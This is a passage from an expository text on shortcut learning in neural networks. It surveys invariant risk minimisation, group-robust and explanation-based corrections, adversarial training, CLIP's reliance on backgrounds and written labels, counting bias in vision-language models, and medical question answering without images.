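Developers often know where their data came from even if they can't name the shortcut. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that the usual practice of shuffling data from all sources together discards this information. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue.

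Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every source, or environment. It splits the network into a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a classifier $c$ that turns them into an answer:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, c} \sum_{e} R^e(c \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c \in \arg\min_{\bar c} R^e(\bar c \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The condition requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment at once. This is too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

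$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} R^e(s\,\Phi) \Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the final score, and the derivative shows whether multiplying all scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose the wolf collection comes equally from two countries, and the snow rule is right on 98% of the photos from one and 92% from the other. The best single probability for its answers is 0.95. That is too low for the first country and too high for the second, so the derivative is about −0.09 in the first and +0.09 in the second. The animal rule is right 90% of the time in both, so its derivatives are zero. Summed over the two countries, the loss is 0.40 for the snow rule and 0.65 for the animal rule, but the snow rule's squared derivatives add up to 0.0156. The animal rule therefore has the lower penalized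 loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used to study gradient starvation. In the test set, where the colours pointed to the wrong label, IRM classified 66.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. *Fishr* (2021) notes that a model using only shape would score 75%. It also lists the original experiment's settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials and included a $\lambda$ of about 91,257.

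Later work found that this success did not generalise well. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which some features keep their relation to the label and others change it between environments. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM finds the right solution if there are more environments than dimensions of unreliable features. With fewer environments, its solution uses unreliable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower loss than the right one. Ground, light, season and camera could easily fill dozens of dimensions in a photo collection, and few developers have dozens of sources to treat as environments.

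For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and behave like the right solution on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the unreliable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. So a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped relying on those correlations, although the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor.

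Replacing the original condition with a penalty causes its own problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured digits to two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, and gives environments in which the penalty version learns a worse predictor than ordinary training. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports experiments on a different set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a model trained on grey digits worked perfectly.

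### The April 2026 comparison

Researchers developed these methods in separate traditions, under names such as robust optimisation, invariance and the Clever Hans effect, and rarely compared methods across traditions. In April 2026 Delzer and Bender tested methods from several traditions on the same networks, in harder conditions than the original papers used. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, of which each rare group made up 8 and 2. They trained ResNet-18s from random weights on five image tasks, four of them in two versions, and then tried to correct each trained network.

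They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods that use explanations. P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every picture's representation. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits pictures until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. For example, if an edit adds snow to a photo of a husky and the network then calls it a wolf, the edited photo is added to the training set labeled as a husky.

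The table averages the results over all nine datasets. The first column of figures is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean on six datasets and the second highest on two. On the ninth, a version of a breast cancer task with tissue from two hospitals, it did not raise the mean. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally work better when data are scarce, and that CFKD is the most reliable of them.

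The ranking partly reflects how the comparison was designed. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. CFKD needed no group labels, but a real expert would have to judge four edited pictures for every original, or about 4,000 for most of the datasets. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it got no new pictures. For most datasets, Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on 32 pictures from the training set, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so there was little left to correct. They acknowledge this, and that group DRO normally trains a network from the start instead of repairing a finished one.

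Delzer and Bender's more general finding is that choosing between corrected models is unreliable when the validation set has few pictures from a rare group. With two such pictures, measured accuracy on the group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the model chosen after a large search for settings may have got both right by luck. This problem affected RR-ClArC most, since small changes in its settings had large effects. Delzer and Bender also tried to replace hand-made group labels with the groups of heat maps that SpRAy finds. The SpRAy labels were good enough to use on only five of the nine datasets, and in one rare group only 20% of them were right.

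### Unnamed groups and continuous predictions

Developers may not know all the groups that matter. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission from group DRO has one of two results. Either the ordinary network is already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some best solution for those groups does worse than the ordinary network on the omitted group. The proof doesn't establish how often this harm occurs.

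Their method, MARLA, needs no group labels for training. It gives each example in a held-out set a weight proportional to

$$e^{\gamma (1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ sets how much the mistakes count. With $\gamma = 3$, an example with $p = 0.1$ gets about 11 times the weight of one with $p = 0.9$. MARLA then finds the few directions along which the weighted examples vary most in the network's last representation, and learns a correction to the class scores that can use only those directions. The restriction leaves few numbers to fit, which makes it harder to memorise the rare examples.

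Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets. When no group labels were available, even for choosing settings, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ordinary training by 6.1 points on hospital records from intensive care, but by only 0.9 on GRACE, an international registry of heart patients. IRM did worse than ordinary training there, scoring 89.9% on the worst group against 93.3%. Since MARLA only reweights features that the network already computes, it presumably can't help a network that never learned the intended feature.

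All these methods assume a fixed set of classes. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict a number, such as a person's age or the temperature in an outdoor photo. Groups are harder to define when the target is continuous. In one experiment, a network had to estimate how far a handwritten 2 was rotated, and each background colour appeared mostly with one range of angles. The errors grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour. In a comparable classification task with nine digit classes, the network mostly either got a combination of digit and colour right or failed on it completely.

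This smoothness means that nearby angles, and colours with similar ranges of angles, carry information about each other. Xu and colleagues therefore weight a rare combination using both its own count and the counts of similar combinations. If it has 2 examples and the same range of angles has 40 in a similar colour, adding 70% of the first count to 30% of the second gives an effective count of 13.4, so the 2 examples get less extra weight than they would from their own count alone. The method improved results on images, environmental data and computer code, but it still needs a label for the cue.

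### Adversarial training

For the turtle's kind of error, the standard remedy is to train on the errors themselves. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual form in 2017:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; -\ln p_w(y \mid x + \delta) \Bigr]$$

For each photo $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximization searches the allowed set $\Delta$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to classify the altered photo correctly. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The objective resembles group DRO's, but the maximum is over changes to a single photo instead of over groups of photos.

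The network also loses accuracy on ordinary photos, by 4.5 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Their theory predicts such a loss because the network stops using faint patterns that predict the label.

Many defences that need less computation seemed to work at first and then failed. An attacker normally calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and some of these defences only disrupt that calculation. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to one of a few levels before the network receives the photo. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the calculation returns zero and the attack stops, although changes that fool the network still exist. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the change and applying it only when testing the result. If the defence alters photos at random, the attacker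 can average over the alterations with Expectation Over Transformation, the method used to make the turtle.

Athalye, who led the work on the turtle, used both techniques with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2018. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on disrupting the calculation. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training resisted attack much better, because it changes how the network responds to perturbations and leaves the calculation intact.

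Progress since then has been slow. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In 2024, when the best networks were right on nearly all unaltered photos, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on this test, three points above the previous record. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the score only slowly, towards a limit of about 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because the attack had altered some pictures so much that they no longer showed the original class. The network is therefore about 16 points behind people, rather than the 26 points that separate it from a perfect score. However, the changes were made to fool a network, and an attack designed for people might lower their score.

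Such scores also apply only to the chosen set $\Delta$. A network trained against changes of 8 steps has no guarantee against the turtle, whose texture changes were larger and sometimes noticeable, or against the toaster sticker, which replaces part of the picture.

### Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the other

Balancing the groups removes the link between snow and the label, but it leaves any faint pattern that predicts the label equally well on snow and on grass. The invented pattern in the cat and dog photos, for example, would remain after subsampling. IRM might even favour the pattern if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, because it would then be as invariant as the animal's shape. So there is no reason to expect these remedies to protect a network from a turtle with an adversarial texture.

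Adversarial training makes a network rely on features that people can see, but this may not fix the wolf problem, because snow is one of those features. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer for 99% of ordinary photos but only 80% under attack, because a small perturbation can blur the difference between two similar muzzles. Suppose also that snow gives the right answer for 95% in both cases, because no small perturbation can remove it. Ordinary training would then tend to make the network rely on shape, while adversarial training would tend to make it rely on snow.

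Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that adversarially trained networks relied more on spurious features across five collections of photos, including Waterbirds and the composite images of Xiao and colleagues. In a linear model they also analysed, the result depends on the kind of attack. When the attack limits the total size of the change, adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious features. When it limits the change to each input value separately, this happens only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the intended ones. Backgrounds may often meet that condition because they usually fill more of a photo than the animal does.

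They also found an effect in the other direction, where a spurious correlation in the training data can make a network harder to attack, as long as the correlation still holds in the test photos. To make the network classify a husky on grass as a wolf, an attacker has to overcome the evidence from the grass as well as from the dog.

These results count against the strong version of the claim that both failures have one cause. If reliance on unintended cues were a single tendency, a treatment that reduced it for faint patterns should not increase it for backgrounds. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which training rewards any predictive feature and the two failures involve different features. Adversarial training penalises fragile features, whether or not the makers intended them, and group-based methods penalise features whose link to the label varies between groups, whether or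 not they are fragile. A developer who wants protection from both could put both maxima into one objective:

$$\min_w \; \max_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{k \in g} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; -\ln p_w(y_k \mid x_k + \delta)$$

This would rule out the snow rule in the wolf collection, because the rule has a high loss on huskies on snow even without a perturbation. But the developer would have to specify both the groups and the perturbations in advance, and the network would have to avoid memorising the rare photos and their altered versions.

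## Whether larger models and broader data remove the problem

Broader training data might weaken shortcuts without anyone having to name groups or perturbations. Suppose we add to the wolf collection 9,000 photos from many other places, in which half the animals of each kind stand on snow. The snow rule is then right on 5,450 of the 10,000 photos, or 54.5%, while the animal rule is still right on 90%, so training now favours the animal rule.

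Broader data works against correlations that occur by accident in a single dataset, but less well against correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between polar bears and snow.

### What web-scale training improved

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web and released in 2021, raised hopes that broad data would help. To classify a photo, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a wolf", and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. Since it needs no further training on a labelled collection, it cannot learn that collection's quirks. On test sets designed to make ImageNet networks fail, CLIP lost much less accuracy than those networks.

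*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on photos with strong and weak spurious cues. CLIP's advantage shrank considerably when the researchers fitted a new last layer to its features on ImageNet. This left the features unchanged, so much of the advantage seems to have come from not learning ImageNet's own correlations. Adversarially trained networks came last, as the results of Moayeri and colleagues would suggest. Models tended to do poorly on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

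More recent results are also encouraging. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling photos of a class from photos with only a spurious cue for it, and that larger versions of CLIP did even better. According to *LAION-C* (2025), older tests with blurred or digitally corrupted photos no longer present web-trained models with unfamiliar conditions, because such photos are common on the web. It introduces harder distortions and compares models with people using 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models often did better than the best person.

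That is a large improvement on the networks of 2018, but it was measured on pictures that are hard to make out, not pictures with a misleading cue. People and models also made different mistakes. Their agreement on which pictures they got wrong ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.4, where 1 is complete agreement. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't imply that they use the same features.

### Animals on usual and unusual backgrounds

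Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that tests built around ImageNet's shortcuts would miss the shortcuts in web data. They collected recent animal photos from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each kind of animal, they measured one CLIP model's accuracy on every background. If accuracy varied by more than five points, they kept the photos with the backgrounds on which the model scored highest and lowest. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photos on easy backgrounds and 5,926 on hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

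| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the test | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
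| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Increasing the training set from about 400 million images to 2 billion hardly reduced the drop for ViT-L/14. A much larger network trained on the same 2 billion images did better, and so did a network the size of ViT-L/14 trained on carefully filtered data.

The ImageNet networks did surprisingly well, but the comparison favours them because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that caused errors in a CLIP model. A test built around an ImageNet network's errors might well have reversed the ranking.

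The drops also have causes other than the background. The CLIP model used to build the test recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of vultures in trees. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss on CounterAnimal to such differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar species. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), isolating the animal from its background left the gap almost unchanged for some of the better CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another.

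*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a cleaner test of CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the same birds on different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had not been trained on this dataset, so it must have learned the association between waterbirds and water from web data.

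Wang and colleagues also argue that learning from captions does not by itself protect against spurious correlations. In a simplified model, they prove that if a background takes up much of the picture and almost always appears with a certain caption, training matches the caption to the background. They then made a dataset in which each of nine classes had its own background colour 80% of the time. CLIP models fine-tuned on it with captions were no more robust to changed colours than models fine-tuned with ordinary labels. Any robustness CLIP has therefore probably comes from the variety of its data.

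### Shortcuts found from a model's mistakes

CounterAnimal tests one kind of cue that its makers chose in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started instead from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o, which accepts both pictures and text, had wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue might explain, and 194 remained after people checked its suggestions. One example shows a person with an umbrella in sunshine, where a model might take the umbrella as a sign of rain.

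For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The 124 cues that remained came from about 1% of the original errors. The true share may be higher because the filtering was strict, but these cues don't account for most of GPT-4o's errors.

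None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original photos, where guessing would give 40.7%, but these scores overstate the problem because every photo was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The results for o3 and o4-mini on the generated pictures are more informative, since neither model was used to choose the cases. With the cue present, they scored 50.0% and 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources they scored 85.5% and 82.0%, although those questions were not matched to the generated ones. In the one pair of Llama 3.2 models, the version with 90 billion parameters did worse on both sets than the version with 11 billion. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

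### Written labels and computed attacks

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label could make CLIP misclassify an object. When they stuck a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Like the toaster sticker, the note is a visible attack, but a person can make one with a pen and without any knowledge of the network.

The weakness makes sense as a shortcut, because words in a web picture often match its caption, and reading them is a good way to predict it. *From What to How* lists misleading text among four recurring causes of CLIP's errors and reports that CLIP is much more vulnerable to it than to other spurious visual cues.

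*SCAM* (2025) tests newer multimodal models on photos of objects with misleading words attached. The attack still worked, and words added to the image by software were as effective as real ones. Many of these models combine a vision encoder, often a version of CLIP, with a language model that answers questions about the encoder's output. The weakness seems to come from the encoder, but a larger language model reduced it, so scale does help at least partly with this failure. A larger language model may be better at recognising that a word on a note doesn't identify the object it is attached to.

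There is less reason to expect broad data to stop computed attacks like the one on the turtle, because these attacks do not depend on a link that is common in the data. CLIP was trained on varied data, yet Salvatore and colleagues turned random noise into pictures that the model matched to a chosen caption.

### Familiar things with an altered detail

Some correlations are so reliable that more data can only confirm them. Chickens, for example, have two legs in practically every photo and text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to break such correlations and asked models to count. They gave birds a third leg and Adidas shoes a fourth stripe, and altered flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the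 altered images, and 75.7% of their answers were familiar but wrong. Accuracy was 2.1% for animals with an extra leg.

Two studies tested newer models. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, used ordinary and altered images from five areas, including logos and brain scans. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. They tested 16 models, as well as people who saw each picture for a few seconds.

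| Test | Model | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 16.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 16.6% |
| | o4-mini | 100% | 20.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
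| | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The scores of about 17% and nearly 50% come from different tests, so the rise between them doesn't measure progress. Vo and colleagues included tasks that are hard for people too; with limited time, people scored between about 45% and 96%. Sun and colleagues reminded the models of the usual fact before asking about the picture, which makes the test harder. The companies have since released newer models than those in the table. Still, the gap is large within each test. In the 2026 counting test, 77% of the errors on altered images were exactly the usual number. If the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be more scattered.

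Information about the altered detail seems to reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. This resembles the Waterbirds results, where a network had learned to recognise the bird but its last layer relied on the background.

The sight of the familiar object is the main trigger for the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the pictures, average accuracy rose to 38.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions and found almost no change. Blurring everything except the part to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Missing parts were harder than extra ones. For instance, models were far more likely to report the usual number when a four-legged animal had lost a leg than when an animal had gained a tail.

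It is debatable whether relying on such knowledge is a shortcut in the same sense as relying on snow. Outside a laboratory, "two" is nearly always the right answer when someone asks how many legs a chicken has. But someone who asks a model to count probably wants to know what is in this particular picture, especially if it shows a faulty product or an unusual patient.

The evidence on size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the familiar wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller versions. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every family they tested except Gemma 3. Their best result, 64.6%, came from Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which beat Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both presumably larger.

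### More thinking and closer looks

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Vo and colleagues found that this helped with chess pieces, where reasoning models scored over 26% and the others under 10%. Across a wider set of questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may produce the longest reasoning on the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall does not prove that too much reasoning lowers accuracy.

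When Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images had been digitally altered raised the average across all 16 by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were tested with reasoning switched off, so their scores may understate what they can do.

A model can also crop or enlarge a picture to look more closely. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for this, but it used them for only 29.7% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. When it did use them, longer use was associated with higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues supplied the enlarged detail themselves instead of leaving the choice to the model. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The small size of the detail was evidently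 not the only difficulty for those open models.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can pick up shortcuts from text alone. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. If questions about geography often share the same sequence of parts of speech, a model may treat the sequence itself as a sign of geography. In their example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

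To test this, they fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, with a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then asked for the same facts using a pattern from another subject area.

| Size of OLMo 2 | Usual pattern | Usual area, reworded | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
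| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

Larger models handled rewording better than smaller ones, but they did no better with a pattern from the wrong area. Replacing words in the usual pattern with their opposites hardly lowered accuracy for models of any size.

The experiment may overstate how serious the shortcut is in practice. Shaib and colleagues used neutral sentences, such as "X has an association with Y", so that the wording wouldn't reveal the subject area. This left the pattern as one of the few clues to which fact was needed. A person who had learned the same material might also have been unsure what to answer when the pattern changed.

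The shortcut also appeared in models without this extra training, but its strength varied widely between models and tasks. On a standard task of judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction followed a pattern from another area. Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81% on a test of whether one sentence implies another. GPT-4o's results on the sentiment task also suggested some reliance on the pattern.

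### Medical answers without the image

Models that answer questions about images can sometimes score well without them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. When the researchers asked about images they had never supplied, the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. None of the four named models is now its maker's latest.

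Part of the retained accuracy comes from guessing. On questions with four options, a model that is right 75% of the time with the image would keep a third of that accuracy by choosing at random. But guessing can't explain what happened when Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must have contained patterns that gave away many of the answers.

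In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for those patterns in 175 questions from a medical journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0%, so its earlier success had depended on the original wrong options, which Gu and colleagues call shortcut learning. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the image makes irrelevant options easy to rule out. They also found modest gains from one generation of models to the next. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images, mostly because it declined to answer, which would be the better response for a doctor.

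All these experiments show what a model can do without the image, but not that it ignores an image it has. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models do this by keeping each question fixed and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. If the first X-ray showed the condition asked about and the second did not, the answer should change.

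One of the five multimodal models, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever the image. Mistral Small 4, the largest at 119 billion parameters, changed its answers about as often when a new X-ray left the correct answer the same as when the new X-ray reversed it. The other three used the image, but in the reversed cases they repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only image features, not the questions. It kept 40.5% of its correct answers after the same swap, compared with 46 to 52% for the three multimodal models. Much of the failure to change answers therefore comes from ordinary mistakes in reading X-rays, and a smaller part may come from the wording of the question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50 to 73%.

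### Training on examples that break the link

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training permits a model to ignore the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that uses only the question has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$, which measures how uncertain the answer is once the question is known. The best model that also uses the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The image is therefore worth

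$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where the right side is the information that the image adds about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", using the image lowers the loss by 0.69. If 99% are "yes", it lowers the loss by only 0.06, so training has little reason to teach the model to look. This value depends on the questions and images and not on the size of the network, so more data of the same kind does not change it.

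Ordinary training sets also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the loss does not train the model to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues added such cases, pairing each question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. They trained ten models this way, some several times with different random seeds. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88% of the questions with a missing or wrong image. Afterwards they did so for 3 to 18%, mostly when the wrong image was of the same kind as the proper one. Training the models to refuse in general, without these images, did not have the same effect.

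However, models sometimes declined when the image was fine. For one model trained four times, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so a developer would have to check each trained copy.

Yang and colleagues got a similar result with the cues from SpuriVerse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters on generated pictures in which a cue pointed to the wrong answer, then tested it on photos with cues that were absent from this training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The test covered only about 25 cues, but the gain is much larger than any from better prompts. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, which they take as a sign that the model had been using such cues to get those questions right.
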